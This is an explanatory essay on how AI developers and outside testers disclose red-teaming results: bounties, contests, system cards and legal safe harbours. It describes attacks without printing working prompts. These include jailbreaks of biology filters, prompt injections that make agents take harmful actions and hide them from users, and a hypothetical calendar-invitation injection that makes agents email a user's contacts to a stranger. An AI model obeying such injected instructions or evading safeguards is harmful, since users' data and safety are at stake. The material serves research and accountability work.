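| OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts | The model without production safeguards | Number of prompts not stated, perhaps 370 per category | Refused 91.5 to 98.3 per cent, depending on the category | Not stated |
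| OpenAI's automated searches | The model with its safeguards | 200,000 GPU-hours for one portion | New cyber jailbreaks, number not stated | Mitigations added, with testing still under way |
| Four private organisations | The model with its safeguards | Not stated | No qualifying jailbreak | Lesser findings not stated |
| SecureBio's biology requests | A version with safeguards | Not stated | Refused 82.9 per cent of harmful requests and allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless ones | Not stated |
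| Gray Swan's prompt injections | A version with safeguards | 1,810 attacks, with up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5 per cent success within 15 attempts | Not stated |

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing SecureBio's finding that about 17 per cent of the requests SecureBio wanted refused got a substantive answer. Some of those answers may have been fairly harmless, since SecureBio had noted when testing GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers varied in risk. OpenAI also published the limits of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) study of whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning. The institute had little time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

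The last column is the weakest. In the card's opening safety overview, OpenAI says Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't disclose until chapter 10 that its own searches still found jailbreaks, and it doesn't say there how many remain usable.

### Examples that influenced decisions

A card that disclosed everything Ahmad and colleagues list as possible disclosures would cover the questions about versions and testers quite well. But the list's only item on findings is "select examples" that influenced decisions, so the card could still omit the number of attempts, the number of flaws found and whether anyone fixed them.

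Choosing examples by their influence on decisions probably favors problems the developer dealt with. If testers report a flaw and the company decides to accept it, their report may seem to have had no influence.

The paper's examples fit this pattern. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 2 found that "visual synonyms" could get past its ban on sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. OpenAI also built safeguards to stop GPT-4o from imitating users' voices. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI studied the ability further. These examples show why red-teaming is worth doing, but readers can't learn from them how often OpenAI heard about a problem and did nothing.

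There is still a reasonable case for publishing examples. A count can mislead if 300 of 400 findings are rewordings of one prompt, or if a rude joke counts the same as instructions for making a nerve agent. One well-described example can also explain a new kind of failure better than a total can. The best solution is for the developer to publish both and briefly explain how it chose the examples.

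Findings can also reappear in later cards as percentage scores on automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took testers' prompts on misinformation, explicit images and self-harm, had GPT-4 write more like them, and turned the results into tests it can run on every new version with little effort. But a later model may do well on such a test because its developer has spent a year fixing those problems. A high score is then good evidence that the old flaws haven't returned, but weaker evidence that there are no new ones.

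### Two counts of the gpt-oss recommendations

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could give it dangerous biological or cyber abilities through further training. It asked METR and other outsiders to review its method.

METR made 17 recommendations. METR says OpenAI indicated in the model's system card that it had incorporated 9 of them, but METR's table adds up to 8. The table below separates the six recommendations METR classed as highly urgent from the rest.

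| Category | Urgent, implemented | Other, implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| All | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI counted a recommendation that METR calls "partially addressed" and leaves out of its count. That would bring the total to 9. OpenAI and METR could also disagree about one of the 11 less urgent recommendations, which METR doesn't list individually. OpenAI's card includes a readout of which recommendations the company applied and why, so readers can look for the extra one there.

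METR counted fairly generously. It had asked for plots showing how results on the biology and cyber tests changed as the model got more computing time per question. OpenAI provided them for only one test, but METR counted the recommendation as implemented. A stricter reader could count 7.

OpenAI incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, including most of those METR thought urgent but only about a quarter of the rest. The total alone doesn't show that difference, and it also depends on what METR was allowed to recommend. OpenAI limited the review to additional tests and better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

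The partially addressed recommendation may be the most important of the 17. METR wanted OpenAI to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders can't check whether it set them before seeing the results.

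METR did this review under an NDA, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR's discussion of this recommendation originally compared the published paper on the tests with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions. Readers know that the draft and the published paper differed in some way relevant to the criteria, but not whether the change made the criteria clearer or vaguer.

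This removal had no obvious connection to attackers. Other evaluators who see drafts could ask for a clause letting them describe changes between a draft and the final version, at least where the changes affect their recommendations.

### A flaw that SecureBio found before launch

A second account can also reveal a flaw that the developer fixed before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the same day as the model GPT-6.2 Astra. Two weeks later came SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), with a timeline:

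| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio got access |
| 30 October | It delivered preliminary findings |
| 6 November | It received updated versions |
| 13 November | It delivered its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model |

In one of its tests, SecureBio asks a model to help evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. With the outer biology filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request throughout, so the filters would probably have protected the public anyway. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals important, because a jailbreak might get past the filters and OpenAI may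 turn them off for trusted users.

The earlier score shows that a safeguard had almost disappeared from a version of the model less than three weeks before launch, and that outside testing caught the problem. The final score of 100 per cent alone would suggest that nothing had gone wrong. It is therefore worth checking a card for results from earlier versions and for who repeated the test after the fix. In this case, SecureBio repeated it itself.

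SecureBio chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model. SecureBio's full technical report assesses the work against AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for transparent independent assessments. If a developer included a similar self-assessment in its system card, readers could find the gaps more easily.

### Government findings in a developer's words

Government testers can get deeper access than private ones, but the public may read about their findings on the website of the company whose models they tested. In September 2025 OpenAI described its work under voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

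OpenAI's description of the CAISI finding is informative. OpenAI says the testers found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

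The account omits the exact date of the report, the number of attempts behind the 50 per cent figure, and the name of whoever checked the fix. The date would be useful because CAISI attacked the product after its release, and customers had already been using it with the vulnerabilities.

OpenAI is vaguer about the UK institute, which began testing its biology safeguards in May 2025. The institute had unusually good access, including prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI, some led to product fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement and some to further training of its classifiers. A reader can't tell how many fall into each group, or whether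 any led to no change.

OpenAI also reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. It writes that, towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. This seems to mean that the institute could still find such attacks. OpenAI argues that it would probably have banned an ordinary attacker long before they succeeded, which is plausible for someone using a single account. Someone who spread the work over many accounts might last longer, and OpenAI doesn't discuss that possibility.

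This kind of page is the developer's account, even when a government did the testing. OpenAI chose which findings to describe, and it wrote the page partly to promote the partnerships. A list of reports published by the institutes themselves, with dates and whether each flaw was fixed, would be better evidence, even without technical details.

### Safety, trade secrecy and reputation

Developers may omit a result because it would help attackers, help competitors, or look bad, and they may have more than one of these reasons. A reader can usually see that something is missing but not why it was left out.

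Safety is easiest to recognise as the reason for withholding information when the developer says what it has withheld and the danger is temporary. While testing Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's system card omits the product names and the details of the attacks because some systems may remain unpatched. That reason will weaken as the maintainers release fixes and people install them. If OpenAI still hasn't named the products years later, readers can fairly ask why.

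The danger from biological information doesn't expire in the same way. OpenAI keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks out of the card as information hazards, but says it showed them to selected outsiders for feedback, which is some reassurance. Its explanation for what it left out of the safeguards chapter as a whole is harder to assess. OpenAI calls the chapter a public summary of an internal report that contains details unsuitable for disclosure, "such as" information useful to attackers, so it may also have withheld details for other reasons.

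Trade secrecy could plausibly explain why a system card omits details about training methods, computing or the design of a filter. A filter's design would also help attackers, so a reader can't tell whether the company withheld it to protect trade secrets or to prevent attacks. Neither motive explains a missing number of testing hours very well. An attacker would learn little more from it than roughly how difficult an attack would be, and a competitor would learn little more than that.

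Even so, an omission that neither safety nor trade secrecy explains doesn't prove that a company is protecting its reputation. The four organisations that tested Astra may have asked for anonymity, and whoever wrote the chapter may not have thought to include their hours. Suspicion is more reasonable if a developer publishes a type of figure only when it is flattering, which can be checked by comparing several of its system cards.

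Later publication can also cast doubt on an earlier reason for secrecy. In 2025 OpenAI would not give METR its thresholds for High biological capability. The Astra card lists an "indicative threshold" for each of OpenAI's four biology tests at that level. For example, the threshold on questions about faulty laboratory protocols is 54 per cent, and Astra scored 41 per cent. These may not be the thresholds METR asked for, and OpenAI still doesn't give a fixed rule for combining the four results. But if OpenAI could safely publish such numbers in 2026, it is hard to see why publishing similar ones a year earlier would have been dangerous.

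The strongest evidence comes from someone who has read the missing material and can say so, as METR did with Anthropic's redacted reports. If their contracts allow it, the four private organisations could provide such evidence for the Astra jailbreak tests without revealing any prompts, by publishing only their hours, their number of attempts and how many lesser jailbreaks they found.

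## Estimating what private bounties leave out of the record

Participants in a private bounty may not be free to publish even their hours or number of attempts, so outsiders often have to interpret the lack of any announcement. OpenAI does not seem to have announced an outcome for any of its biology bounties by mid-August 2026. When it turned the GPT-5.5 round into an ongoing program on 9 July, it raised the reward but did not say whether anyone had won the original one. It had added no result to the program's page by 13 August, 17 days after testing of GPT-5.5 ended. In July 2026, a year after launching the ChatGPT agent bounty, OpenAI still listed it as "now open for applications".

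The July announcement is weak evidence that nobody had yet won OpenAI's main prize. In April OpenAI had offered that prize only for the first true universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and in July it was still offering a reward for one. But OpenAI may have switched from a single prize to a reward for each jailbreak.

### What silence can tell an outsider

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone in a private bounty found a universal jailbreak. Out of 100 such bounties, testers would find a universal jailbreak in 50 of them. The other 50 would be clean, meaning that nobody found one.

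If neither the developer nor the testers publish outcomes, none of the 100 bounties has a public result. Half of them involved a jailbreak, so the outsider's estimate stays at 50 per cent.

Now suppose the developer publishes 40 per cent of bounties with a jailbreak and 50 per cent of clean ones. It then withholds 30 of the 50 with a jailbreak and 25 of the 50 clean ones, so 30 of the 55 unpublished bounties had a jailbreak. Silence therefore raises the probability of a jailbreak slightly, from 50 to about 55 per cent, because this developer is a little more likely to stay silent when testers succeed.

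If the developer has to publish the outcome of every completed bounty, outsiders don't need to estimate what was left out. If no result appears by the deadline, either the developer has broken the rule or the bounty isn't over.

| Who publishes, and how often | Silent bounties with a jailbreak | Silent bounties without one | Chance of a jailbreak, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 | 50% |
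| The developer: 40% of successes, 50% of clean results | 30 | 25 | About 55% |
| The developer: 10% of successes, 90% of clean results | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Only winners, 80% of the time | 10 | 50 | About 17% |
| The developer, always | 0 | 0 | Silence can't occur |

If outsiders know that a developer publishes mostly good news, they can treat an unpublished result as strong evidence that testers succeeded. But the published results will be misleading. Suppose testers succeed in 50 of 100 bounties, and the developer publishes 10 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the clean results. The public sees 5 successes and 45 clean results, and anyone counting them would conclude that testers succeed in a tenth of bounties rather than half.

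The row about winners shows the evidence an NDA can remove. Most people who beat a famous company's safeguards would probably like others to know. If winners were free to announce it and 80 per cent did, silence would be fairly good evidence that nobody had won, even if the developer never published anything. Under an NDA that covers all findings, outsiders can infer nothing from the winners' silence, and the estimate goes back to 50 per cent.

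OpenAI's behaviour looks most like the first row. Three rounds without a published outcome make it more likely that the company doesn't publish outcomes, whatever they are, so they shouldn't be read as growing evidence of three jailbreaks.

The starting estimate usually matters more than the silence. With the 40 and 50 per cent publication rates, an outsider who starts at 10 per cent ends at about 12, so it is worth looking for a better starting figure than 50, for example in outsiders' published tests of the same model. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, which would justify a higher figure for the earlier bounties. FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol, which would justify a lower figure for GPT-5.6.

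### Exercises with published results

A developer can report the result of a private bounty without giving away an attack. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a private bounty and a public challenge that tested filters meant to block questions about weapons. In the private bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and none succeeded.

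The number of participants makes this clean result much more useful. If the 183 were typical of a larger pool of testers and worked independently, the true share of that pool who could succeed in similar conditions might be as high as 1.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With only five participants, the same result would be consistent with a share of up to 45 per cent.

Anthropic then opened an updated version of the filters to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, which Anthropic estimated took about 3,700 hours. Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000, named them and described the types of strategy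 that had worked, without publishing the winning prompts.

Organisers of other open exercises have also published their numbers. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, with a prize fund that Infosecurity Magazine put at $500,000. The target was gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the open-weight model that METR had helped to review. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a German research centre whose team did well, gives the number of participants.

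Two more exercises took place at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In 2023 participants attacked eight companies' language models, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 exercise, in which participants looked for ways in which OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell short of its documentation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week contest run by Gray Swan and gives more recent figures, with the models named.

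| Exercise | Participants | Attempts or entries | Successes or awards | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | No total in the organisers' summary | The conversations, without the developers' names |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 | 200 flaw reports | $7,400 paid out of $10,000 | The organisers' paper, the model's documentation and their standard replies to reports |
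| gpt-oss contest, 2025 | More than 5,900 | More than 600 entries | Ten winners | Entrants' own write-ups |
| Gray Swan prompt injection contest | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successful attacks | Success rates for 13 named models, and 95 attacks |

The exact number of conversations in 2023 comes from the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. ITPro Today reported that participants submitted 2,702 of their results for judging.

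An attack that counts as a success in one of these exercises may not count in another. In the Gray Swan contest, an attack usually succeeded if it made an AI agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user, and a single run was enough. Reviewers at DEF CON in 2024 wanted evidence of a systematic failure, and sent most reports back at the first check because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The software there recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the runs that had worked. The reviewers also introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, but stopped paying them for jailbreaks after the first day because there were so many.

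The organisers also differed in what they withheld. The 2023 data omits the developers' names, so readers can study how chatbots fail but can't tell which developer's chatbot failed. Ranking the developers would have been unfair anyway, because some supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied models with extra filters.

In the Gray Swan contest, attackers succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, while the UK and US government institutes received all the attacks. This division seems sensible because the public can compare products without receiving a supply of working attacks. Employees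 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, so people at all three companies evidently accept that organisers can publish success rates by model name.

Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models in an earlier, much larger contest, which it ran for a month with the UK institute. In a smaller contest on African languages, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. The organisers turned these into a benchmark of 4,216 verified tests, about a tenth of the number submitted.

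The gpt-oss contest made the most detail public, because entrants could publish their methods. One entrant, ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, describes fifteen teams presenting their work at a closing symposium, including one whose attack also worked on OpenAI's o4-mini. Much less is public about what OpenAI did with the entries. When the contest began, Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, asked for a transparency report on how the company would act on the findings.

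### The government exercise that nobody published

The US government study that The Decoder reported on is a useful check on the idea that silence means testers found nothing. Participants have since confirmed much of the story. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) write in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that Humane Intelligence and an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" ran the exercise during a security conference on 24–26 October 2024. Four model owners submitted systems for testing.

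The organisers recruited testers through an earlier online contest that enrolled 457 people. Entrants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel assistant to make mistakes and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers chose the team from the 30 highest scorers. In *Red Teaming 2*, a member of that team describes attacking four models, including one that answered questions from documents and one that generated video avatars.

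The same tester writes in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team's report on the vulnerabilities never appeared, and that WIRED covered the work in August 2025. The tester hints at politics by noting that "it was January 2025", the month the US administration changed. The timing fits The Decoder's account of political pressure, but the tester offers no direct evidence of such pressure.

The figure of 139 new attacks comes from press coverage in The Decoder; neither the tester nor Kennedy and colleagues give a total. The Decoder also put the number of researchers at about 40, which may include people outside the group of top scorers. Still, it is fairly clear that the testers found many attacks, wrote them up and saw no report published.

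The exercise was also meant to test a risk framework for generative AI that NIST, the US standards agency, had published for companies to use. The testers applied the framework's risk categories to real products and assessed how useful they were, so the public lost that assessment as well as a list of flaws. Any company considering the framework would have wanted to see it. A year later, Kennedy and colleagues discussed the exercise publicly in a short paper that describes its design but gives almost none of its results.

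Governments can publish this kind of work. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, released its observations from a 2026 exercise in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested AI applications for data leaks (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

### Whether open contests can stand in for private bounties

A developer could object that open contests attract different people and use easier targets, so their results are weak evidence of what happened in a private bounty. The point about targets is largely right, because an organiser could get almost any success rate by choosing how hard to make the target. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed an open contest in which 217 active players faced 11 challenges. About 98 per cent of them solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34 per cent solved the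 last.

Some of the published contests used fairly easy targets. A winner at DEF CON in 2024, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought OLMo and its guardrails were less advanced than GPT-4. McGregor and colleagues found during the event that OLMo's filter was more permissive than the organisers had intended. In the Gray Swan contest, attackers could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

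OpenAI had already deployed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it invited people to attack the biology safeguards on both, so the results of those bounties would have described products that customers were using. In this respect, the bounties differ less than they might appear to from public events, which Singh and colleagues criticize for only letting people evaluate systems that companies have already built.

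The point about participants is harder to judge. OpenAI selects applicants with experience in red-teaming, security or biology, while anyone could enter Anthropic's public challenge. But a few skilled people produce many of the important results in open contests as well. In the Gray Swan contest, one participant wrote a group of 63 near-identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. At DEF CON in 2024, one security engineer won $2,350 of the $7,400 paid, after reviewers had rejected his early reports. Attracting one or two people like these may matter more to a bounty than having 500 participants instead of 50.

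Anthropic's two tests come closest to a fair comparison, because they used versions of the same defence and took a similar number of hours. The 183 private participants found no universal jailbreak, and the 339 public participants found one. This doesn't show that the public group was better, because if each private participant had the same 1 in 339 chance of success, all 183 would have failed about 58 per cent of the time.

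The conditions also favoured the public group. The private group tested a prototype that refused too many harmless questions, so it was probably harder to get past. The public group had eight questions instead of ten, and an automatic grader quickly told them whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find that out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have updated them as attacks came in.

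An outsider therefore can't use open contests to determine whether someone won OpenAI's bounty, or even to reliably estimate the chance. That strengthens the case for publishing the outcome, since nothing else in the public record can replace it. Anthropic's private bounty shows that it would be enough to publish the number of participants, their approximate hours and whether anyone succeeded.

The results of a private bounty could matter to other developers too. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on all 13 models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. These were prompt injections, and jailbreaks of biology filters may transfer less well. If they transfer similarly, a jailbreak from a private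 bounty on a well-defended model is more likely to work on rivals' products than most attacks that open contests find on weaker models.

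## Reporting a flaw found outside any contract

Someone who finds a flaw through an ordinary customer account usually hasn't signed an NDA, so she can warn every developer whose models it affects and choose her own publication date. But she accepted terms of service when she opened the account, and she may accept more terms when she files a report.

Suppose a graduate student finds that hidden text in a calendar invitation makes AI agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI email the user's contacts to a stranger. A company might suspend her account, threaten to sue her or never reply, and a reporting form might require her to keep the flaw secret. She can reduce most of these risks before she sends anything.

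### Terms of service as a barrier

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, and the developer can then close the account or sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of popular systems forbade jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. The developers meant these rules for malicious users, but did not make clear when researchers could test without breaking them.

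The paper's evidence that the rules deterred testing came largely from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. They knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, did so most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers, but it describes how Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated its "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

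Other effects were less visible. Some researchers chose tamer subjects, such as text rather than images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many waited to see how companies treated whoever went first.

This evidence can't show how many people the terms deterred, because the discussions left out anyone who had never started. The authors also thought OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so uncertainty may have put off more people than the suspensions did.

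Meta's Llama models were popular with researchers partly because they could download and test them without an account that could be suspended. If the calendar trick also works on an open-weight model, the student can do most of her experiments there and only a few confirming runs on the hosted agents. She should keep copies of her prompts, outputs and dates somewhere she can still access if her account is suspended. She should also use invented contacts. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable data breach, so a test with real people's details could cause trouble for the company as well as for her.

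### The protection researchers asked for in 2024

In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary promises. Under one, a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. It would waive any conflicting terms of service and treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The promise could not protect the researcher from criminal charges.

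The paper also called for someone other than the developer to make the final decision about what counts as good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher could follow the rules and still not know whether she was protected.

Under the technical safe harbour, developers would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. They would also offer a transparent appeal and reinstate accounts suspended by mistake. This protection is harder to provide because a researcher's jailbreak looks much like a criminal's. The paper suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance. Each body would be responsible for misuse under its own access keys. A developer unwilling to let others approve researchers could have suspensions reviewed afterwards, ideally by someone independent.

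An obvious objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. The paper's reply is that protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer would judge afterwards. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, stop if they came across private data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Judging conduct afterwards works fairly well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a developer may have to decide whether to suspend a suspicious account while an attack is still under way.

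### What companies and bounty platforms have done since

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors thought the scope remained ambiguous. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a follow-up with 34 authors, asked for safe harbours again in 2025. It also called for standard flaw reports and for disclosure programs that coordinate the handling of flaws affecting many models. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the authors also wanted developers to report what they did about flaws. One author promoted the proposal on Bugcrowd's website.

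In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to refrain from legal action and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if a third party brings claims over authorised work. According to CyberScoop, the framework builds partly on the US Justice Department's earlier decision not to seek criminal charges over good-faith security research. That decision does not prevent companies from suing researchers.

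HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so the student would need all three developers to adopt it, and perhaps the maker of the calendar software too. The announcement names no adopters, though it lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers. It does not mention account suspensions, so a company could perhaps adopt the standard, decline to sue her and still close her account. Before testing further, she should check each developer's current policy and save a dated copy.

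### The copyright exemption request

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council wanted to extend it to other harmful outputs. Opponents included an app developers' association and groups concerned with copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs.

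The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended refusing the request in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. Petitioners had to prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024), and they failed mainly on causation. The office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that contract terms, and the platforms' enforcement of them, were what restricted the research.

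The Register looked at three barriers that researchers had described:

- Accounts. Logging in with a valid password does not bypass the login system, even if the user breaks the terms of service or opens a new account after a ban. Hacking the login system could violate section 1201.
- Rate limits, which cap how often a user can send requests. A researcher who spaces out her requests is complying with the limit.
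- Safeguards. A nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through the filters, so the filters do not control access to the system in the sense the law requires. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

The Register supported her conclusion with a sentence from the 2024 safe harbour paper itself, which said that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions. A copyright exemption would therefore not have prevented them.

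The refusal still helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the office to confirm that these techniques don't violate section 1201. A student who only types prompts, or hides text in an invitation to her own agent, now has a government document that supports her on this point. It is weaker than a court ruling because the Register based it on what she called a limited record. It also doesn't protect the student from claims that she broke her contract or the anti-hacking law.

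The Register invited researchers to return in the next round if they could show that section 1201 was harming their work. That round is now open, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents until 22 February 2027.

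### Choosing where to report

The student now has to find the right recipients. In their 2026 FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen of the experts were academics and nine worked for AI developers. Many of the AI researchers did not know about existing channels, especially those at OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which one applied to a particular flaw.

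The table gives the study's main findings for each system. Four belong to developers and take reports only about their own products, while the others accept reports about anyone's products. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, and 0DIN is a bounty program run by Mozilla. AIAAIC and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, both track AI incidents.

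| System | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Coordination with others | Required answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, content reports | Safety incidents | No | No | No | 6–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
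| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | No | Yes | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | No | No | Yes | 15 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | Yes | No | 6 |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | Yes | Yes | No | 7 |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | No | Yes | No | 9 |
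| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |

Nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with others and three accept anonymous reports, but only CERT/CC offers all three for any company's products. If it accepts the case, it is a good choice for someone who fears retaliation or has found a flaw that affects several developers. It would probably be less interested in a report that a chatbot gives biased career advice.

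A "yes" under public disclosure means publication is possible. OpenAI's Bugcrowd program is marked "yes", although Bugcrowd keeps reports confidential by default. The student should read the terms before she submits, because refusing the reward later may not free her to publish. If a form requires permanent silence, she can look for a security address that doesn't require it, or go to a coordinator.

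The AI Vulnerability Database, AI Incident Database and AIAAIC can all put a flaw on the public record, but the study found that none of them coordinates with other organisations. A researcher would do better to report the flaw to them after the developers have fixed it, or when her disclosure deadline arrives.

Evidence of some flaws is illegal. For example, if an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher may commit a crime by keeping them or attaching them to a report. Only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on this. Anyone who comes across such material should stop testing and ask the authorities how to report it without making copies.

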